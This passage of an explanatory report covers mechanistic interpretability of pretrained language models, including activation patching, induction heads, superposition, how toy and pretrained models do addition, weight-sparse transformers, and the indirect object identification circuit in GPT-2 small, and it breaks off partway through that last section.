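# Explaining specific behaviours of unmodified pretrained language models

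## What there is to explain, and the parts of a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A chat assistant builds its replies by running such a model repeatedly, adding one piece each time. Engineers design the training procedure, which adjusts the model's numerical weights to improve its predictions, but nobody writes the rules that the finished weights implement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it.

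One way to work on that gap is to take a language model just as its developers trained it, pick a single behaviour, and explain how the model produces it. The behaviour is often very small, such as finishing a sentence with the right name.

### Behaviour, mechanism and reasoning

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant which of two restaurants to book for dinner with a vegetarian friend. The prompt describes both menus, and the assistant names the second restaurant. The model's *behaviour* is a regularity that anyone can check from outside, in this case its tendency to name the restaurant with meatless dishes when given prompts of this kind. The *mechanism* is the set of internal steps that cause this behaviour: which parts of the network respond to the menus, where they send that information, and how it raises the score of the second restaurant's name. The model's *reasoning* is the set of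 intermediate conclusions and considerations that led to the output, whether or not the model wrote them out. The model may have chosen the second restaurant because of its menu, or because that restaurant came last in the prompt.

Behaviour on its own is weak evidence about the other two. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. Kosinski found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic stories in which a character holds a false belief. When Ullman made minor changes to the stories, performance dropped significantly. A model might pass the original tests by keeping track of what each character knows, or by matching patterns from similar stories in its training data, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

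Millière and Buckner ask for a causal explanation that identifies the parts involved, how they interact, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Saying that the model predicts the next word or multiplies matrices does not explain a specific behaviour, because it is true of every output the model produces. On the account of causation they use, one thing directly causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists approximate such interventions with drugs and brain stimulation. Interventions on a neural network can be much more precise, because software can read and overwrite any number inside the model.

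### One prompt through a transformer

These models are transformers, the network design behind GPT and most of its rivals. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model gives "Paris" a high score. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to describe the steps between the prompt and the score, which later research on circuits has largely adopted.

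A tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. "Ralph" with a space before it is often a single token, while without the space it splits into "R" and "alph". The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, from a table it learned in training. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each later layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. The stream does no processing itself, so at any depth it is the original vector plus everything the layers have added.

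The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, which here belongs to "in". At the start, that stream holds nothing about Paris or towers. If the model had no layers, it could only use the fact that some words tend to follow others, as "Obama" follows "Barack". To predict "Paris", it has to move information from "Eiffel Tower" into the stream at "in".

*Attention heads* do the carrying. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that appears in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. A head's output at position $i$ is

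$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself). The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive numbers that add up to 1, and they fix how much the head takes from each position. They come from the query-key part of the head, two matrices that compare the stream at $i$ with the stream at every $j$. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, fixes what the head copies from a position once the weights have selected it. On our prompt, a head at "in" might place most of its weight on "Tower" and copy over whatever the stream there holds about location.

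Because the query-key and output-value parts are separate computations, a researcher can study each by itself. The separation also explains some strange errors. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analysed, a single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because it cannot take all three words into account together.

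An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) follows the heads in each layer. It works separately at each position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the stream. MLP layers have been harder to explain than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of the models they analysed and called that a major weakness of their work.

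At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, because adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Researchers therefore usually measure the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". A positive value means that the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome".

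### Features and superposition

A vector of several hundred numbers is hard to interpret, so researchers describe what it holds in terms of *features*. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes in its activations, the numbers it computes while running. For the token "dog", these might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

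The common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that features present at the same time add together. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". However, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three possible definitions of a feature and do not firmly commit to any of them.

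Few neurons in a language model seem to stand for just one feature, and many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was active only occasionally, it stored extra features along directions that were not at right angles to one another. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint trace of others, but features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. The experiment shows that superposition happens in small networks trained on artificial data, but Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far this carries over to real language models.

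If superposition is common in language models, researchers need a way to find the directions other than reading neurons one at a time. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate small network trained on a model's recorded activations. It learns a dictionary of directions and approximately rebuilds each activation by adding a few of them together.

### Circuits, and how researchers test for them

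A *circuit* is a subset of the model's parts and connections that is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers represent the model as a graph, with parts as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and a circuit is a piece of that graph. They choose what counts as a node. Early work on image models used features. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used attention heads, and proposed three criteria for judging a circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The choice of nodes greatly affects the size of the search. For the five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), counting heads and MLP layers gives 234 to 1,188 nodes per model, while counting individual MLP neurons gives about 229,000 to 350,000.

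Finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it, so claims about circuits rest on interventions. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone could decode the letters from the ripples, even though the pond does not represent anything.

The simplest intervention is *ablation*, which removes a part's contribution to see how the model's behaviour changes. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the part's usual output as a constant background. Wang and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results with zero ablation were noisy. They switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the part's average output over many prompts. But an average can also be an unusual value. If a part's outputs lie around a circle, their average is at the centre,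 which the rest of the model may never have received as input.

*Activation patching* is more targeted, because the substitute value comes from a real run of the model on another prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", where the right answer is now "Rome".
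3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one part with the value saved from the clean run.

If "Paris" recovers in the third run, the overwritten part matters for choosing between the two cities. To put a number on it, Zhang and Nanda divide the recovery by the total gap:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

where each term is a logit difference. Here is an invented example for a single attention head:

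| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 9 | −1 |
| Patched | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The head restores (1 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 50% of the difference. This does not mean that it is half of the mechanism, because its saved activation already reflects what earlier layers computed on the clean prompt. A head late in the model can score well just by passing on results computed by earlier parts. The scores of different parts also need not add up to 100%.

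The patch could also have produced the same 50% without raising the logit for "Paris". If it had left "Paris" at 8 and lowered "Rome" to 7, the difference would again be 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that a patch can do this merely by damaging the model, and advise checking the individual logits. They still prefer the logit difference to the alternatives. A part that adds a fixed amount to the stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whereas adding 2 to one logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

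Patching also works in reverse, by inserting corrupted values into the clean run, and the two directions can give different results. Suppose a behaviour depends on a part that fires only if two earlier parts, A and B, both carry the right information. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Restoring clean values therefore tests whether a part is *sufficient* to bring the behaviour back, while inserting corrupted values tests whether it is *necessary* to keep it. A refinement called path patching limits the change to a chosen connection between parts.

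All of these results depend on the pair of prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre picks out parts that handle which landmark is under discussion. It will miss parts that detect that the sentence is in English, because both prompts are in English. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version of the prompt to find those. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Earlier work by Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject's name by adding random noise to its vectors, and located factual recall in early-to-middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, noise again gave a clear peak around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another real one, as in the Colosseum example, made the peak much less visible. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and they recommend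 using real substitutes, though they do not call the noise results illusory.

### What "unmodified" and "pretrained" mean

Ablation and patching change a model's activations during a single run but not its weights, so a model studied this way still counts as *unmodified*. Training a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations also leaves it unmodified, because the dictionary is a separate object. The same is true of building a replacement model, a more readable approximation used for tracing. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) classifies such methods as post-hoc analysis, meaning tools that researchers apply to a trained, fixed model. However, a dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the error can carry over into explanations that rely on it.

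What "unmodified" rules out is changing the architecture or the training so that the model becomes easier to read. The changes come in several forms:

- An activation function that makes more neurons respond to a single concept, one of the earlier attempts that *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reviews.
- Training that forces most weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with comparable pretraining loss.
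- A bottleneck of labelled concepts inside the network, with extra training objectives to make the model use it, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

The B-cos language models that Gao and colleagues describe are outside the scope of this report. They begin as pretrained models, but their developers then alter the transformations inside them and train them further to make their explanations more faithful. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* is harder to classify. It uses "bridges", linear maps that connect an existing dense model to a sparse one trained to go with it. The readable circuits are in the sparse model, so what they reveal about the dense model depends on how well the bridges translate between the two.

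This report uses "pretrained" loosely. Strictly, pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and the result is a base model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. They do this to make a more useful product, and although it changes the weights a good deal, it leaves the architecture unchanged. This report therefore counts both assistant models and base models as unmodified pretrained models. Li and Subramani study both kinds, running the same tests on the base and instruction-trained versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B.

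## Why study pretrained models rather than toy ones

A *toy model* is a small network that researchers train on one narrow task so that they can understand it. Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability used toy models, and there are still good reasons to use them. Unmodified pretrained models are harder to explain, and the explanations are usually less complete. Whether they are worth the extra work depends partly on how much of what researchers learn from toy models is also true of pretrained ones. Researchers have studied induction heads and addition in both kinds of model.

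### What toy models offer

Researchers can know the correct explanation of a toy model in advance, for instance by building the network from a short program. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 circuits of this kind to grade explanations written by AI agents. Such grading is much harder with an ordinary model because nobody knows the correct explanation.

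Researchers can also explain a toy model completely. A network that only adds two numbers below 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, and a researcher can run all of them. GPT-2 small has far too many possible inputs for that, and any part of it that matters for one behaviour probably does other things on other text.

The third argument is that a mechanism found in a simple model may also appear in a large one. If so, researchers can work it out in the simple model, where that is easier, and then look for it in the large one. The best example is the *induction head*.

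### Induction heads

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, in the attention-only models mentioned earlier. These are a borderline case of a toy model, since they had only one or two layers but learned from ordinary text. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the prompt. Suppose a story introduces a character called Quillby, which the tokenizer splits into "Quill" and "by". When "Quill" comes up again a page later, the next token is very likely "by", even if the name appears nowhere in the training data. The model needs two heads in different layers to predict this:

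1. At the first "by", a head in the first layer places its attention on the token just before, "Quill", and copies its identity into the stream. The stream at "by" now records both its own token and the one that came before it.
2. At the second "Quill", the induction head in the next layer forms a query that amounts to "which position has 'Quill' just before it?" The stream at "by" matches, so the head places most of its attention there.
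3. The output-value part of the induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "by".

A one-layer model can't do this. Its heads all run at the same time, so when a head compares the second "Quill" with the earlier positions, none of those positions yet contains information about the token before it. The head can at best find the earlier "Quill", which is one position too early. Elhage and colleagues also tested repeated sequences of random tokens. The induction heads still worked, so they weren't relying on associations between particular words.

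*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then looked for these heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain *in-context learning*, which they defined as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. In each model with at least two layers, most of the improvement came in a short window early in training, when induction heads also formed. One-layer models showed no such sudden improvement. They then changed the architecture so that each position's key also contained some of the previous position's key, which made the first head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also improved suddenly.

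Removing the induction heads from small models made in-context learning much worse. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* does not report these ablations for the largest models, where the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together. The mechanism did carry over to the 13-billion-parameter model, but some heads there that fit the definition of an induction head also did things the two-layer account doesn't cover. For example, given the same sentence in several languages, they attended to the word that came next in the translation.

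### What toy models might miss

The most obvious reason to study pretrained models is that they are the ones people use. Findings about a two-layer network help explain why a chat assistant gave a particular answer only if the assistant works the same way, and checking that requires looking inside the assistant.

Toy models also differ from pretrained ones in how they are trained. A network trained on a single task with a small, clean dataset may have the spare capacity to develop an elegant algorithm. In pretraining, the same task appears only occasionally among billions of other sentences, so the model might do better with a patchwork of mechanisms it has already learned. If so, toy models would show what a transformer *can* learn but be a poor guide to what ordinary training produces.

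Finally, pretrained models contain structures that nobody would have thought to build into a toy model. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues came across attention heads that perform a task when the heads that normally perform it are removed.

Addition is a good test of these worries because researchers have explained it in unusual detail in a toy model and have also studied it in several pretrained models.

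### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30% of the possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a kind of delayed jump called *grokking*.

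The algorithm behind it is addition on a clock face. With a modulus of 12, for example, 9 + 5 is 2.

The embedding first turns each number into a point on a circle, 30 degrees for each hour. The number 9 sits at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. The number 5 sits at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values with two identities from school trigonometry:

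$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = (0)(-0.87) - (-1)(0.5) = 0.5$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = (-1)(-0.87) + (0)(0.5) = 0.87$$

The point with cosine 0.5 and sine 0.87 is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same place on the circle. The output weights then score each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed point. The answer 2 gets the maximum score, 1.

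The trouble is that its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, which is close. With 113 points on the circle the closest wrong answer would score above 0.998. The network's solution is to use several clocks, whose hands turn at different speeds, and add up the scores. Here is the same sum with a second clock whose hand moves five hours for each unit:

| Candidate | First clock | Second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
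| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads its nearest rivals by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five clocks, whose hands moved 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps round a circle of 113 for each unit added.

The evidence for this account is very good. A sum of cosines at those five speeds explains 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single clock, and replacing all 433 with their formulas had no effect on accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the part of the neurons' activations along the ten directions used in this account, a cosine and a sine for each clock, the network's loss (its prediction error) fell by half. Removing those ten directions and keeping everything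 else made the loss worse than that of uniform guessing.

Knowing the mechanism also let them watch it develop. They deleted the five frequencies from the outputs of checkpoints saved during training, and measured how much the network's performance on its training data depended on the clocks. The clocks built up gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, which favours smaller weights during training, removed the memorised answers. From the accuracy curve alone, the network would have seemed to learn the method all at once.

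But a small network trained on this task doesn't always learn the clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Its title claims a single algorithm at a more abstract level, but predicting the actual circuit would still require knowing how the network was trained.

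An explanation can also depend on choosing the right mathematical description. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime found a mess of frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a less readable method than they do for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the analysis. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Computing the frequencies over the exponents instead of the numbers shows that the network again uses a few clean clocks. If researchers can misread a network this small, they should also be somewhat cautious about a messy picture of a large model.

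### Addition in pretrained models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, four open models that had not been further trained on arithmetic. They report most results for Llama3-8B and say the other models gave similar results. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four basic operations, and every number was a single token.

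Nikankin and colleagues first patched attention heads and MLP layers one at a time, with values from an unrelated sum such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two sums' answers changed. Only a few heads mattered, and each copied one number or the operator to the last position. From about layer 16, MLP layers at that position produced the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit of heads and MLP layers with average values, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by the correct answer's logit relative to the highest logit.

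Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single neurons in the later MLP layers. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the arithmetic. Most of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or the result has a particular remainder. For "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and see it as something between an algorithm and memorisation.

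To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and by less on sums that didn't fit. The model still got most of the fitting sums right, which makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. Switching off the neurons from all the heuristics relevant to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from irrelevant heuristics.

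The labelling is the weakest part of the case. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into heuristic types, but they devised the types by looking at neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if the prompts that activated it overlapped with the expected ones by more than 60%. They acknowledge that the types reflect what humans find recognisable. The ablations are better evidence because they show that the labels predict which sums the model will get wrong.

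The mechanism also develops differently than in the toy model. In Pythia-6.9B, whose training checkpoints are public, heuristics already explained most of the arithmetic at the earliest checkpoint analysed, 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000. More of the neurons found in the final model appeared as training continued, with no sign that one mechanism replaced another, although something different could have happened before then.

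Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with GPT-J as the main example. They took the clock algorithm from Nanda and colleagues as their hypothesis. They found that the vector for a number in these models lies close to a *helix*, a curve that circles round as it climbs. The climbing part grows with the number, and the circular parts repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. These periods are natural for a model that learned from decimal numbers, since a number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 units, for example, gives its last digit, whereas the toy network's five speeds have no such meaning.

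In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 take the helices for the two numbers and produce a helix for their sum. Layers 19 to 27, along with a few attention heads, turn this helix into logits. To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the sum's helix to the activations at the last position and patched the fitted values into the model. At some layers, this nine-parameter fit did better than a general-purpose summary of the same activations that keeps the 27 directions along which they vary most. It is hard to see why such a restrictive formula would do so well if the helix had little to do with the calculation.

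### Do the two accounts conflict?

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" and "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" disagree less than their titles suggest, because they describe different things. The first describes the information in the residual stream, where numbers are represented as a helix, while the second describes how individual neurons respond, which it explains as a set of heuristics. For 47 + 85 = 132, Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that is active whenever the result ends in 2 as a heuristic, but that neuron could equally be responding to the circle in the helix that repeats every 10 units. A neuron that is active for results between 130 and 150 could be responding to the helix's linear component. A large collection of such neurons is one way to turn a helix into an answer.

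Researchers disagree about the word "algorithm". Zhou and colleagues found that language models use periodic features for addition, which Nikankin and colleagues later called only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark count the sum's helix as compelling evidence for the clock algorithm, but they do not know exactly how the MLP layers produce that helix. Researchers can see the products of sines and cosines in the toy network's neurons, but in GPT-J they can see only the two inputs and the result, and the step between them might be trigonometry or another bag of heuristics.

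On present evidence, pretrained models represent numbers partly as circles and use those circles in addition. Researchers might not have thought to fit a circle without the clock found in the toy network. But a few clean clocks do not fully explain how pretrained models add. Deleting everything but the clocks improved the toy network's performance, whereas pretrained models rely on thousands of overlapping neurons and still get some sums wrong. Someone who had studied only the toy network would have expected a simpler mechanism than the one pretrained models use.

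These results apply to models that treat a number like 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that takes each digit as a separate token might use a different method, perhaps one closer to adding in columns.

### Training models to be readable

A third option is to train a language model on realistic text but force its internal structure to be simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers did this with models similar in design to GPT-2, trained on Python code. After every training update, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remains, so researchers have few connections to trace for each neuron.

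They then tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and for each task pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit still does the task when everything else is replaced by its average, and removing the circuit from the full model badly hurts performance.

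A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end in one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the preceding text, so a higher average means deeper nesting. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports this error, and ordinary dense models of similar ability made it too. That is encouraging, although a dense model might fail on long lists for some other reason.

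Finer checks also favour the sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes an automated test that switches off a single weight, has a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tries the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, against 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short rule. A neuron can also have more than one meaning. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe a public viewer for OpenAI's model, which they say is not yet fully validated. One neuron they show has strongly positive values for the keyword "for" and strongly negative values for the built-in function "sorted".

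A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, in training and in use, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a model of a given size, more zeros also mean worse predictions. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but OpenAI's researchers could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. OpenAI's paper says it will be infeasible to train frontier models this way.

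The link to ordinary models is therefore important, and the researchers tried to establish it with the bridges described earlier. They gave a four-layer dense model and the sparse model paired with it a string that opened with a double quote. They then shifted the sparse model's signal for quote type towards its single-quote value and used a bridge to translate the shift into the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

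The result shows that the dense model has a direction for quote type and that the sparse model can help find it, but not that the dense model uses the same nine connections. The paper also calls these results preliminary, and they cover only two hand-picked signals in one small dense model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways forward, which are extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models and developing more efficient training methods. For now, a weight-sparse transformer is a good source of hypotheses about ordinary models, much as the modular addition network was.

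### Is GPT-2 small a toy too?

If the objection to toy models is that nobody uses them, it now applies to GPT-2 small as well. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. Llama-3-8B is more than 60 times that size, yet it is far less capable than GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Khan and colleagues used to explain its circuit for adding three numbers.

Size was only one objection to toy models. GPT-2 small learned from a broad mix of web text, and nobody chose its training data to bring out one mechanism. Any circuit in it had to develop in the same heads and neurons as everything else the model learned. This sharing, which the modular addition network lacks, is the source of surprises like backup heads. Some research has also moved on to larger models. The heuristics for arithmetic appear in a model with 70 billion parameters, and Olsson and colleagues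 traced induction heads in models with up to 13 billion.

The objection is much stronger for abilities. GPT-2 small can't hold a useful conversation or work through a long problem, so researchers can't use it to learn how a model does those things. A mechanism found in GPT-2 small might also change in a larger model, or become one of several that do the same job, and the only way to know is to repeat the work on the larger model.

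A task such as completing "226 − 68 =" is still a toy task when the model has 70 billion parameters. Researchers prefer tasks with a fixed template and one right answer because these make patching easy and are more likely to have a compact circuit. The behaviours explained so far were therefore chosen partly because they looked explainable, and they may make other behaviours seem easier to explain than they are.

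## Tracing one behaviour by hand: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They worked backwards by hand from the model's output to the names in the prompt and identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. By 2024 this was the most studied circuit in any language model, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). Later researchers have corrected parts of the explanation and found gaps in others.

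### The task

Wang and colleagues call the task *indirect object identification*. In the example, John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple rule gives the right answer:

1. Find all the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once, which here is John.
3. Output the name that is left.

They generated their test sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. Each template comes in two orders. The example above has the order ABBA, where A is the indirect object, B is the subject and the last letter is the answer. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order BABA.

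Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. In a sentence with exactly that difference, "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John". However, the right name's average probability was only 49%, because the sentence could also continue with a word like "the" or "his". The logit difference compares only the two names, so a circuit found with it explains how the model favours one name over the other, but may leave out whatever makes it predict a name at all.

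### Path patching and mean ablation

Ordinary activation patching is imprecise for tracing a circuit because it combines a head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads. If a researcher overwrites the output of a head in layer 5, for example, every later layer responds to the change. Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching* to measure one connection at a time.

The method needs a second sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice here, so the sentence has no single right answer. To measure how much a "sender" head matters to a "receiver" further on, they took these steps:

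1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the sender's output with its value from the three-name sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original output, and let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record what the receiver gets as input in this run.
4. Run the original sentence one last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

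If the receiver is the final residual stream, patching measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. The receiver can also be a single input to another head: its *query* (from the attending position), its *keys* (from the positions it might attend to) or its *values* (what it copies). Patching into a head's query shows which earlier heads influence where it attends.

To remove heads altogether, Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, again with the three-name sentences. These sentences contain no repeated name, so a head's average output over them doesn't carry the information that a name was repeated. An average over the ordinary task sentences would erase which name occurs twice but preserve the fact that some name does, because all of those sentences repeat a name. Wang and colleagues also computed a separate average for each template, so that the average at a position that always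 holds a verb, for example, comes only from verbs.

### From the output back to the names

Only a few heads, all in the final layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero), pushed the logits towards the right name. At the last word, "to", these *name movers* placed an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object.

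Two more checks suggest that name movers copy whichever name they attend to. The more strongly they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues then took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a name mover's output-value matrix and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

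Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attended to names but lowered those names' logits. Wang and colleagues called them *negative name movers* and speculated that they stop the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Wang and colleagues next had to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They looked at the queries, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key seemed unlikely to contain much information about the task. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a large effect through the queries. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four heads *S-inhibition heads* because the heads reduce attention to the subject. At the word "to", these heads attend mostly to the second "John".

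The S-inhibition heads could be copying the name itself from there (a *token signal*) or information about where the name first occurred (a *position signal*). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names keeps the token signal but reverses the position signal. Replacing the names with random ones in the same arrangement keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. These are the resulting logit differences:

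| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
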